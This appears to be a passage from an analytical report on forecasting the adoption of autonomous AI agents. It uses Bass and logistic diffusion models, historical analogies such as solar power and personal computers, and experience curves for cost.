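Bemmaor and Lee's *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002) shows that the bias can go either way, so adding a fifth or a quarter to every estimated ceiling would make some estimates worse. The paper, which includes twelve sets of real data, found that the estimated ceiling fell as later data came in if adoption had a longer late tail than the Bass model allows. The early estimates in those cases had been too high. The ceiling rose when the skew went the other way. A forecaster can't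 reliably tell from the early years which case applies, because the skew depends on the shape of the whole curve.

A more flexible curve doesn't reliably do better than the Bass curve, because early data don't contain the information needed to estimate the extra parameters. Bemmaor and Lee tested one that includes the Bass curve as a special case. On real data, it gave better forecasts one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster than the Bass model's at two and three periods. Van den Bulte and Lilien similarly found, across six innovations, that adding free parameters made the estimates less stable.

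In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data and derived a rule of thumb for how much of the curve a forecaster needs to see. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. This is a useful minimum standard, but most series on agents are unlikely to meet it.

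The rule is hard to apply to a technology that is still spreading, since you have to know the ceiling to know when half of the curve has passed. A fit can't settle this if early fits tend to put the ceiling at twice the current level, because adoption will then keep appearing to be halfway there. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, so the 20% doesn't include the error from using the wrong kind of curve.

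### The record with solar power

Solar power looks like a good test of diffusion curves because many countries have decades of records and its growth surprised most official forecasters. In each of its outlooks from 2002 to 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article on Unearthed, a site run by the campaign group Greenpeace. The actual figure was 50 gigawatts. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that every year the agency updated its starting point to the latest installations and assumed that annual installations would stay at about that level.

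pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the baseline scenario in the International Energy Agency's 2018 outlook had annual solar additions declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035. The world added 511 gigawatts in 2025. However, a review of all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, covered by pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

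An analyst using an S-curve would at least have expected solar installations to keep growing for a while. But a flat forecast is easy to beat when a technology is growing, and the IEA's errors don't show that a diffusion curve would have predicted the right level. Judging that requires checking how accurate past diffusion-curve forecasts were.

Bass curves fitted after adoption has happened match the data fairly well, though the model often needs additions. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell* (2019) fitted the basic Bass model to national solar adoption and found it inadequate in essentially all the countries studied. The fit became satisfactory once the model included shocks, which are temporary changes in the speed of adoption. A forecaster can't add these shocks in advance, because their dates and sizes are estimated from the data the forecast is meant to predict.

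In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026) fitted a logistic curve to home solar installations in Catalonia from June 2016 to May 2024. The fit was very good, with an inflection point in January 2023 and a ceiling of 118,600 installations. When they fitted the full Bass model, p was zero, so the logistic curve was enough. A p of zero doesn't prove that households were copying their neighbours, because different causes can produce the same curve, as the paper notes.

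Catalonia is a favourable case because its data run past the inflection point, which Callau-Boix and colleagues say is necessary for good estimates. By May 2024 the region had 102,858 home installations, already 87% of the estimated ceiling, so little growth was left to forecast. The ceiling was 15% above the number installed. The paper gives 6%, but it compares the ceiling for homes with a count that includes businesses.

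By contrast, a Bass model fitted to early data on home solar installations in Austin, Texas, missed the number of new adopters by an average of 47% over the next five quarters. Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, fitted the model by nonlinear least squares to 33 quarters of data, from 2004 to early 2012. By the end of the study, only 6.4% of the households that could benefit from solar panels had installed them. They attribute the error to adoption not yet having taken on the S-shape that the Bass equation fits.

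The estimates, 0.0005 per quarter for p and 0.046 per quarter for q, support this explanation. They put the peak about 96 quarters after the start, in 2028, so the fitted curve was still close to exponential during the test, and the data contained no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Policy may also have contributed to the error. Austin announced rebate cuts in advance, and households hurried to install panels before each one, a rush that the basic Bass model can't reproduce.

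Souyris and colleagues got much better results, with an average error of 16%, from a model of individual households that included costs, rebates and the number of nearby installations. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because they chose this version from many others by its performance on the same five quarters. When they used the logarithm of the number of nearby installations instead, the error rose to 55%, worse than the Bass model's 47%. These results come from one city and one test period, so the 47% is an example of how badly an early fit can do, and the typical error may be quite different.

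In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) conclude from data across many countries that logistic curves help explain growth after the fact but are unreliable for projecting it from incomplete data. A curve fitted to the early years may miss the coming inflection point and project too much growth. If it is fitted later, during a temporary slowdown, it may place the ceiling too low and project too little. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, wind or solar growth slowed after a first burst, then resumed at a faster pace than before. A slowdown in agent adoption could be just as misleading if a better generation of agents followed it.

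To avoid relying on one global curve, Jakhmola and colleagues simulated 13,000 artificial worlds of 150 countries each, in which every country followed a curve with one or two bursts of growth. They then trained a machine-learning model on these worlds to predict the eventual global path from the early history of the leading countries. Given data up to 2015, the model projected that onshore wind would supply 7.8% of the world's electricity in 2023, against an actual 7%. Its central projection for solar was 4.8%, which they also count as a close match. In hindcasts for five technologies, the model did better than logistic and exponential curves fitted to the global totals.

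The curves that fit solar power's growth well were mostly drawn after much of that growth was over, and the accurate hindcasts came from a method that uses data from countries further along the curve. Neither approach is available yet for agents, because no country has a completed adoption curve for them. Software engineering uses agents more than any other field, but it may not be a guide to the others.

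### Fixing the ceiling and forecasting less far ahead

Theodore Modis, one of the best-known defenders of S-curves, estimated in 2007 that he had made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he agrees that all fitting programs are biased toward a low ceiling. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that weights recent data most. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He points out that this was within the expected error, and argues that S-curves are useful as long as the forecaster states that error correctly.

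Modis also answers the objection that a new product could upset any curve. If competitors launched powerful new products throughout the period covered by the data, the curve already reflects such launches as part of normal conditions. This reply seems fair for agents up to a point, since new models appeared throughout 2025 and 2026, but two annual readings are a very short record of what is normal.

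The defenders' main remedy is to take the ceiling from outside the data. This removes the parameter that early data determine worst and makes the others easier to estimate. A few quantities have a firm ceiling. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and an oil field can't yield more than it holds. Hansen (2017), in *Limits to growth*, acknowledges that a ceiling is less intuitive for wind and solar power, where it would have to come from various kinds of friction that slow installation. Agents present a similar problem, because the number of organizations sets an upper limit on how many can adopt them, but nothing physical determines how many never will.

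For large organizations, a forecaster could set the ceiling for scaling at 73%, the share that was at least experimenting with agents in 2026, by assuming that organizations not experimenting now never will. The forecast for 2028 is then 61%. This assumption has an advantage over a fitted ceiling because it is easy to state and criticize. It is still a guess, and the ceiling is too low if a few more organizations start experimenting each year. A forecaster could also base the ceiling on estimates from earlier products, but it is uncertain which products resemble agents.

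Knowing the growth rate from outside sources can also improve estimates of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from a logistic curve before its inflection point and estimated the ceiling, whose true value was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This probably overstates the improvement, because they assumed before seeing any data that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, which made their starting guess 1. A forecaster who started from a worse guess would get worse estimates from the same five points.

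Jakhmola and colleagues are more sceptical about fixing the ceiling. They argue that the main difficulty remains, because early observations contain no information about what will slow growth later. A forecast with the correct ceiling but the wrong curve shape can still be years off. They put more trust in the maximum speed of growth, which depends less on the choice of curve and can be estimated once a country has passed its first inflection point. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, found that solar power's fastest growth was typically around 0.6% of a country's electricity supply per year. Countries that started later moved through the stages of adoption sooner but didn't reach higher maximum speeds. Estimating comparable figures for agents would require data from industries or countries where growth has clearly peaked.

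A better fitting method, which some researchers hope for, can't reliably distinguish curves that nearly coincide over the early data. Langrené and colleagues cite work in which a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and mutation, gave unbiased estimates of the Bass parameters from data before the peak. Its wider search avoids a problem with ordinary programs, which can get stuck on values that are better than those nearby but not the best overall. But an unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single case. If three curves differ by no more than two firms over the whole of the data, even a perfect search will pick the one that happens to fit the noise best.

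Forecasting less far ahead is the safer remedy. With ceilings between 50% and 100%, the logistic forecasts for large organizations differ by 8 points in 2027, 19 points in 2028 and 38 points in 2030. The curves have to agree near the data, so a forecast for the next year or so depends much less on the ceiling. It can still be wrong, however. The Austin forecast covered only five quarters and missed by 47%. A change in price or policy can also upset a short forecast, even if the ceiling is right.

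A forecaster can find out how far ahead a series supports a forecast by fixing the ceiling at several plausible values and refitting the other parameters each time. If the fits are all about equally good, the data haven't settled the ceiling, and the forecast should cover the whole range of the fitted curves. The forecaster can also refit the curve without the last one or two readings. If the estimated ceiling rises each time a reading is added back, the latest estimate is probably too low as well. Repeating these checks with a different kind of curve shows how much the forecast depends on the formula. For large organizations, there are only two readings, too few to leave any out, but the range of forecasts under different ceilings is easy to calculate. That range supports a forecast that roughly half of large organizations will be scaling agents in 2027, give or take several percentage points,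 but it supports very little about 2030.

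## Borrowing parameters from earlier technologies when the product keeps changing

A forecaster who has too little data to fit a Bass curve can borrow its parameters from products that have already spread, a method called forecasting by analogy. Companies have used it even for products that weren't on sale yet. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) describes how Bass and three colleagues forecast satellite television subscriptions for 1994 to 1999. They asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. The results were promising but based on only five observations.

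Forecasters usually borrow only p and q. Markets change in size, so an older product's ceiling is a poor guide to a new one's. Most researchers recommend estimating the ceiling from surveys of buyers' intentions, population data or managers' judgement.

### Average values of p and q

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), the best-known source of average parameters, pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. Textbooks usually credit it with averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, the values used in the earlier example with 600 firms. According to the course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, published means range from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.5 for q. New adoption peaks after 5.3 years with the highest p and q in these ranges, and after 16.5 years with the lowest. The parameters of individual products vary more than these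 averages do.

A forecaster can narrow this range by adjusting the average to the new case. Sultan and colleagues relate the parameters to the type of innovation, the country and the method of estimation. Farley and Lehmann (1994), in *Cross-national "Laws" and Differences in Market Response*, describe starting from the overall average and adding the corrections that apply to the new situation. In their review of 18 international comparisons, differences between countries tended to be smaller than differences between products or between versions of the model. For agents, this suggests that the choice of products to borrow from matters more than the choice of country.

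Early data can then update the borrowed value. Suppose older products give a q of 0.38 with a standard error of 0.2, and the first readings for agents give 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives the older products four times the weight of the agent data, and the combined estimate is 0.46. As more readings come in and the standard error for agents shrinks, the combined estimate moves towards the agent data.

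The time between a product's development and its launch may also help predict its adoption. In *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found that among consumer durables, a longer gap was associated with a lower p and a later sales peak. Developers often release agents soon after building them, which would suggest a high p. But software developers don't have to build factories or stock shops before a launch, so a short gap may not mean the same thing for agents as for durables.

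### How accurate analogies have been

Goodwin and colleagues ran one of the few large tests of the method. They fitted Bass curves to American sales of 23 consumer electronics products launched before 1995, then used the results to forecast sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras and smartphones. The test covered 210 yearly observations. They measured each error relative to the product's average yearly sales, because ordinary percentage errors become enormous when early sales are tiny.

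All the methods tested tended to produce large forecast errors. Published average parameters did worse than parameters estimated from the researchers' own data. Averaging across several older products worked better than relying on the most similar one, but using more than five or six improved the forecasts little.

The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting. Goodwin and colleagues excluded older products whose sales didn't give sensible Bass parameters, reasoning that a manager would exclude them too. But a manager can't know in advance whether the new product's sales will also fit the model poorly. Products that failed quickly also leave too little data to fit, so the remaining examples make success look more typical than it is.

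*The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014), a later review, reports only weak evidence that choosing earlier products by their similarity to the new one beats choosing them at random. The earlier test had scored similarity on 13 factors, such as portability and the number of days an average consumer would have to work to buy the product. Whether agents are more like cloud software or personal computers may therefore matter less than people think. The review also warns that forecasting by analogy may be inadvisable for radical innovations, because older products may be unlikely to share their adoption pattern.

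Two studies in the review found that q has been rising over time for consumer electronics, so parameters borrowed from old products may make adoption look too slow. Using recent products doesn't solve this, because their adoption curves are unfinished and their p and q carry the bias of early fits.

### Candidates for agents

No single technology resembles agents in every respect that could affect adoption. The table gives five candidates.

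| Earlier technology | Why it resembles agents | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | A general tool for office work that firms had to reorganize around | Each user needed an expensive machine |
| The internet | Became more useful as other people and firms connected | Needed physical connections |
| Cloud software (rented programs that run on the vendor's servers) | Firms subscribe, and the vendor updates the product continually | People still operate it |
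| Robotic process automation (scripts that carry out clerical steps on screen) | Does routine work without a person at every step | Follows fixed rules and breaks when a screen changes |
| Generative AI chatbots | Same models, vendors and often the same customers | Individuals can start without their employer, and the curve is unfinished |

These technologies spread at very different speeds. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 40% of working-age American adults used generative AI two years after the first mass-market product. The internet had reached about 20% after two years and personal computers about 20% after three. Assuming a constant rate, about 23% of the remaining non-users adopted generative AI each year, compared with about 11% for the internet and 7% for personal computers. Cloud software and robotic process automation are harder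 to compare because organizations buy them and both grew out of older software without a clear launch date.

Chatbots are technically the closest match to autonomous agents, but how fast people adopted them is probably a poor guide to how fast agents will spread. A person can try a chatbot in a minute without asking permission, but someone has to approve an agent's write access to a company's systems. Cloud software and robotic process automation may be better guides to adoption by firms. A forecaster can include all five technologies and widen the forecast range to reflect the differences between them.

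### A published forecast that borrows its growth rate

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) estimates how exposed 236 occupations are to agents in five American metropolitan areas. It multiplies each occupation's score by a logistic adoption curve, so the timing of its results depends on the curve's growth rate, k. It projects that by 2030, 93.2% of the occupations will cross its threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area.

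They had no adoption series for agents long enough to fit, so they estimated bounds from other data. For the lower bound, they fitted a curve to nine annual McKinsey readings on AI of all kinds, from 2017 to 2025. It gave a k of 0.25 and accounted for 70% of the variation. For the upper bound, they inferred a k of about 2.1 from a projection by the research firm Gartner that the share of enterprise applications with agents would rise from less than 5% in 2025 to 40% by the end of 2026. They chose 0.85 for San Francisco, between these bounds, and lower values for the other cities.

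These values are easier to interpret as the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. During that rise, the ratio of current to future adopters goes from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the rise takes 4.39/k years.

| Growth rate k | Basis | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Fitted to McKinsey's readings on all AI | 17.6 |
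| 0.48 | Chosen for New York | 9.2 |
| 0.62 | Chosen for Seattle, Austin and Boston | 7.1 |
| 0.85 | Chosen for San Francisco | 5.2 |
| 2.1 | Inferred from Gartner's projection | 2.1 |

The bounds are so far apart that they rule out very little. They also measure different things, since one is based on organizations that use any AI and the other on applications that contain an agent, even if nobody uses it. The upper bound of 2.1 is the logarithm of the eightfold rise from 5% to 40%, which is the rate for exponential rather than logistic growth. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the same rise needs a k of about 2.5.

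Gupta and Kumar also fitted a curve to the share of job advertisements that mention AI and got a k of 0.13, which would lengthen the passage to 34 years. They reasonably discount this result, because advertisements measure demand for workers with AI skills and the fit was poor. The Census readings of US firms since November 2025 provide a better check. The odds of use grew by about 66% a year, which corresponds to a k of 0.51 and a passage of 8.7 years if the ceiling is 100%. These readings cover all AI, but they are recent and measure use by firms.

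The date of the inflection point matters at least as much as k. Gupta and Kumar put it in spring 2024 for San Francisco, partly because 62% of organizations in McKinsey's mid-2025 survey were at least experimenting with agents. They say adoption reaches 62% of its ceiling one to two years after the inflection point, but with a k of 0.85, it reaches that level in seven months.

More importantly, experimenting with agents is not a useful measure of adoption for forecasting displaced work. In the same survey, 23% of organizations were scaling agents. Counting only those organizations as adopters, and keeping Gupta and Kumar's growth rate and 92% ceiling, moves the inflection point to October 2026 and lowers projected adoption at the start of 2027 from 84% to 50%. San Francisco firms may well be ahead of McKinsey's worldwide sample, but the data don't show that they are two and a half years ahead.

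Gupta and Kumar also test other growth rates. The share of San Francisco occupations that cross the threshold by 2027 is 2.5% with a k of 0.40, 70.8% with 0.85, and 87.3% with 1.20. Most of this range comes from the threshold. Adoption at the start of 2027 is 69% in the slowest case and 89% in the fastest, but many occupations score close to the threshold, so a modest change in adoption moves most of them across it.

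Even this test understates the uncertainty because it fixes the inflection point in 2024, so all three curves pass through 46% adoption that spring. If k were as low as 0.25 with that inflection point, agents would already have been doing 24% of the work in early 2020, before such agents existed. A slower curve needs a later inflection point, so a fair test has to vary k and the inflection point together.

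Gupta and Kumar also compared their scores with employment changes between 2023 and 2024 and found essentially no correlation (−0.04 across 296 pairs of occupation and region), which they attribute to the early date. Steeper job losses in San Francisco in 2025 fit their model better, but those losses could have other local causes, such as conditions in the technology industry.

### When the ceiling rises

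An ordinary Bass curve has a constant ceiling, but agents can do more kinds of work with each new model. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) defines the ceiling as the share of tasks for which an agent is worth using in the long run. An agent is worth using if the value of its successes exceeds the combined cost of its failures, time and supervision.

Suppose a success is worth $100 and running and checking the agent costs $20. If a failure costs another $100, the agent has to succeed more than 60% of the time to be worth using. If a failure costs $900, it has to succeed more than 92% of the time. An agent with a success rate of 70% is then worth using only for the first kind of task. When reliability improves past 92%, the agent becomes worth using for the second kind too, and the ceiling rises.

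A higher ceiling can restart growth that seemed to have finished. Suppose agents do 18% of a firm's tasks, the ceiling is 20% and k is 1. On a logistic curve, adoption is growing by only 1.8 percentage points a year. If a better model raises the ceiling to 40%, growth jumps to 9.9 points a year, although k hasn't changed. A forecast from a curve fitted before the new model came out would be badly wrong, even though the curve had the correct ceiling at the time.

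One measure of what is feasible is the time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, uses METR's 2025 estimate that the horizon was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. This rate needs updating as new models appear. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

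To turn a time horizon into a ceiling, the forecaster needs to know how long people's tasks are. If 50% of a firm's tasks take less than one hour, 70% less than four hours and 85% less than sixteen, then raising the horizon from one hour to four increases the share of tasks within reach by 20 percentage points. The next fourfold rise adds only 15. Each step takes 14 months if the horizon doubles every seven months. The ceiling can therefore rise more and more slowly even if the horizon grows exponentially.

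These shares would be too high for most forecasts. A 50% success rate is too low for work where failures are expensive, and most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear test of success. A forecaster should use the horizon at a higher success rate where one is available and treat the result as an upper limit, since people often don't use all of a model's capabilities.

*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models a technology as growing logistically towards a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. For agents, these could include better tools for managing permissions or software designed for agents to operate. The study is theoretical and doesn't estimate how fast the ceiling for agents would rise.

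Barr instead adds together three successive waves of adoption, each with its own growth rate and inflection point, so a forecaster can revise one wave without refitting the others. But Barr set many of the parameters by judgement, and if early data can't determine the three parameters of one logistic curve, they can't determine the parameters of three curves. It is better to fix a few paths for the adoption ceiling in advance, say flat, slowly rising and quickly rising, and report a forecast for each.

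### When new generations replace old ones

Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, extended the Bass model to products whose generations compete with one another. Each new generation attracts new customers and also takes customers from the generation before it. For three generations, the equations are:

S₁ = F(t₁) b₁ (1 − F(t₂))

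S₂ = F(t₂) (b₂ + F(t₁) b₁) (1 − F(t₃))

S₃ = F(t₃) (b₃ + F(t₂) (b₂ + F(t₁) b₁))

S is the sales of each generation, and F is the Bass curve from before. The time t₁ runs from the launch of generation one, t₂ from the launch of generation two and so on, and F is zero before launch. The potential b is the number of extra eventual adopters a generation brings, multiplied by how much each one buys on average. (The third equation has a misplaced bracket in the survey by Langrené and colleagues.)

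Suppose the three generations have potentials of 100,000, 50,000 and 50,000 tasks a month and have reached 80%, 30% and 10% on their own adoption curves. Generation one would handle 80,000 tasks on its own, but it loses 30% of them to generation two and keeps 56,000. Generation two attracts 30% of its own 50,000 and 30% of generation one's 80,000, for a total of 39,000, then loses 10% of that to generation three and keeps 35,100. Generation three handles 10% of its own 50,000 and the 3,900 tasks taken from generation two, or 8,900. Total use is 100,000 tasks a month, 25% more than the 80,000 with generation one alone. An analyst who tracked only generation one would see a 30% fall in use and miss this growth.

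The equations use the same p and q for every generation, so a forecaster can estimate them from older generations and apply them to the next. This seems more defensible than borrowing values from television sets. It works if customers choose when to move to the new generation, as they might with chatbots and agents.

Borrowed parameters work less well for new models inside the same agent. With a Bass innovation coefficient (p) of 0.03 and an imitation coefficient (q) of 0.38, a generation reaches only 1.6% of its potential in six months, by which time its successor may be out. But a vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight, which moves every customer to the new model at once without any decision on their part. It makes more sense to treat an agent updated this way as one product whose market potential grows over time.

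### When users stop

Langrené and colleagues' survey includes a version of the Bass model with a loss term for adopters who stop. Without its random component, it is:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

Here μ is the rate at which current users stop, and those who stop can adopt again later. Adoption levels off when new adopters replace the ones who leave. In the example with 600 potential adopters, the final level is about 457 firms when μ is 10% a year and 324 when it is 20%. A forecaster who uses the number of firms that could use agents as the ceiling will therefore overestimate the number using them at any one time.

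There is some evidence that firms often give up AI projects. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. These figures don't give a value for μ, because a company can drop most of its projects and keep using AI in the rest, and because the survey wasn't limited to agents.

Trust in agents can also fall without anyone abandoning them. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two VentureBeat surveys on whether organizations let agents change live systems with only automated checks. Among organizations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

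The surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, and the August survey had only 140 respondents, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop may be real, since the share also fell among people with the final say on AI purchases. For a forecast of autonomous agents, such a change can matter as much as cancelled subscriptions. A firm that goes back to having a person approve each step still pays for its agent, but the agent no longer counts as autonomous.

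Use of a product can fall after launch and later recover. Alpay and Alpay describe adoption as the sum of fading novelty and growing usefulness. Suppose that 20% of workers try agents at launch out of curiosity, and that this group shrinks at a continuous rate of 100% a year. Meanwhile, useful adoption rises from zero towards 60%, with the gap closing at a continuous rate of 10% a year. Total use falls to about 13% after 16 months and then climbs towards 60%. An analyst who saw only the first year of data would probably conclude that agents had failed.

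Goodwin and colleagues' review cites two studies that found similar dips in real products. Adoption of many products dropped after rapid growth and later recovered, often after several years. Suggested causes included recessions and buyers waiting for a better version, and the second is easy to imagine with agents. A curve fitted during such a dip may underestimate the ceiling, as with the pauses in wind and solar growth.

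### When one firm runs thousands of agents

A personal computer needs a person to use it, so an office of 100 people had little use for 1,000 computers. The same office could run 1,000 agents if it had enough work and money for them. Earlier technologies may therefore be useful for forecasting how many firms will adopt agents but almost useless for forecasting how heavily each firm will use them.

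If the number of adopting firms doubles while the number of agents per firm rises tenfold, the total number of agents rises twentyfold. Norton and Bass's equations include the amount each adopter buys, but hold it constant within a generation. The number of agents a firm can use is limited by their cost and by the time people have to check the results, not by the number of workers. If each agent's work needs ten minutes of review a day, one full-time reviewer can handle about 48 agents, but if agents become reliable enough to need only one minute, the same person can handle 480.

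### Slow organizations or software that installs itself

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Better models can appear quickly, but people and institutions have to change how they work before they benefit. Factories, for instance, got the full value of electric motors only after owners redesigned buildings and production around them. Barr similarly argues that productivity gains lag because firms first have to pay for new processes and training, and that with major technologies the lag can last 20 to 30 years.

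The quick spread of chatbots is weaker evidence against this view than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying AI and relying on it, and their distinction is supported by the fact that only a small share of people who use generative AI at work use it daily.

Others expect agents to break with the historical pattern because they can do much of the work of adoption themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a company could bring in a sufficiently capable agent much as it would a new remote employee, without first rebuilding its processes around the technology. Use could therefore jump rather suddenly. An agent could also connect itself to old databases, write the missing documentation and test the result. Personal computers did not do this work, so on this view the p and q of older technologies are poor guides.

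Alpay and Alpay offer some support for the idea that easier installation speeds up adoption. They report an experiment with 850 users in which useful adoption grew about twice as fast when AI was deeply built into existing tools as when it was a separate tool. Their statistics call for caution, though, because the paper reports a rank correlation across three groups as significant at the 1% level, which is impossible with three data points.

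Much of the disagreement is about how much of the delay is work that an agent can do. Suppose that adoption in an industry would normally take ten years, with six spent on technical work and four on contracts, regulation and gaining people's trust. If agents make the technical work ten times faster, adoption takes 4.6 years. If technical work accounts for only three of the ten years, adoption still takes 7.3. However fast the technical work becomes, the other years remain unless agents also make it easier for people to agree on who is liable when something goes wrong.

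How much agents can speed up their own adoption probably differs between industries. A small software company can let an agent install itself immediately, while a hospital has to satisfy regulators and insurers first. A forecaster could therefore use a fast adoption curve for software companies and a slow one for hospitals. One could test whether agents remove the bottleneck in adoption by measuring the time between a firm's decision to use agents and their first unsupervised work. If they do, that time should shrink with each generation of agents, in hospitals as well as in software companies.

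## Forecasting costs with an experience curve

Forecasting adoption usually requires forecasting cost, since agents become worth using for more tasks as they get cheaper. A forecaster can use an experience curve, which projects cost from cumulative production, or a time trend, which assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The two methods have been about equally accurate on past products. Their forecasts differ mainly when production speeds up or slows down, and the forecaster then needs to know whether production itself lowers cost.

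### The equation

The straight line that Wright found on logarithmic scales has this equation:

ln(cost) = a + w × ln(cumulative production)

Here w is the slope, which is negative if cost falls, and a sets the starting level. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^w, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^w. If w is −0.32, 2^w is about 0.80 and cost falls by about 20% per doubling. A tenfold increase in cumulative production then multiplies cost by 10^−0.32, or about 0.479, so a $10 task would cost $4.79.

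Learning rates differ widely between products. The table shows some of the slopes that Lafond and colleagues estimated, with the learning rates they imply.

| Product | Slope w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.849 | 44% |
| DRAM memory chips | −0.680 | 38% |
| Solar panels | −0.380 | 23% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.206 | 13% |
| Wind turbines | −0.071 | 5% |

Cost can fall slowly even when the learning rate is high. In the same dataset, neoprene rubber has a slope of −1.447, or a learning rate of 63%, but its cumulative production grew so slowly that one doubling would take about 46 years. Its cost fell by only 2% a year.

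Neoprene's high figure also depends on a guess about how much was produced before records began. Records seldom go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier production by dividing output in the first recorded year by its annual growth rate. If output that year was 100 units, the estimate is 1,000 earlier units at 10% growth and 10,000 at 1%. When the estimate of earlier production is larger, cumulative production grows by a smaller percentage each year, so the experience curve must be steeper to explain the same fall in cost. Anyone estimating a learning rate for agents has to make a similar guess about how much work agents did before records began.

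Some forecasters have no production record to use. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the same equation to parts of fusion plants, such as magnet modules, that might become cheaper with repetition. In such cases forecasters assume a learning rate based on other products, and the quality of the forecast depends on how suitable those products are.

### Fitting yearly changes instead of levels

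The traditional method fits the line to the levels of cost and cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues fitted it to their yearly changes:

change in ln(cost) = w × change in ln(cumulative production) + noise

These versions treat an unusual year differently. Suppose the fitted line puts a product's price at $8, but a shortage has pushed it to $10, and next year's production should lower the price by 10%. A forecast from levels starts from the line and gives $7.20. A forecast from changes starts from the current price and gives $9. Fitting levels assumes that a shock disappears by the next year, while fitting changes assumes that it lasts and that later shocks add to it.

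Costs seem to behave more as the second version assumes. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts based on time trends and found that starting from the latest price made them more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

Fitting levels can also mislead because two series that each move steadily in one direction will fit each other closely even if they are unrelated, like the price of memory chips and the height of a young tree. Lafond and colleagues found a standard warning sign of this in the fit to levels for about half of their products. They acknowledge that fitting changes isn't a good solution, because cumulative production grows so steadily that its yearly changes are nearly constant.

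The slope is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose ln(cumulative production) rose by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 over three years, while ln(cost) changed by −0.10, −0.05 and −0.15. Multiplying each year's two changes together and adding the products gives −0.105. Dividing this by the sum of the squared production changes, 0.34, gives a slope of −0.31, which corresponds to a learning rate of 19%.

### The test on 51 products and technologies

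Lafond and colleagues tested the method with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only earlier data and checked against later data. Chemicals made up a large part of their 51 products and technologies, which also included beer, television sets, memory chips and solar panels. At every date with at least six years of data behind it, they estimated the slope from the latest five yearly changes and forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead. They did the same with a time trend, which projects the average yearly change in ln(cost) forward.

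A 20% forecast error would be ordinary for memory chips but very large for neoprene, whose cost barely fluctuated. To make the errors comparable, Lafond and colleagues divided each log error by the typical size of that product's yearly fluctuations and pooled the results. They also simulated many datasets that followed an experience curve with random noise. The real errors were about as large as the simulated ones, so the historical record is at least compatible with the model.

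The experience curve did only slightly better than the time trend, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods both overestimated or both underestimated a product's cost, by similar amounts. Agreement between the two forecasts is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and averaging them won't reduce the error much.

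Even this small lead depended on knowing future production, which a real forecaster doesn't know. If the slope is −0.32, a forecaster who expects production to double four times when it doubles only three times will put the cost 20% too low, even with the right slope. The time trend needs no production forecast, so it may well do better in practice.

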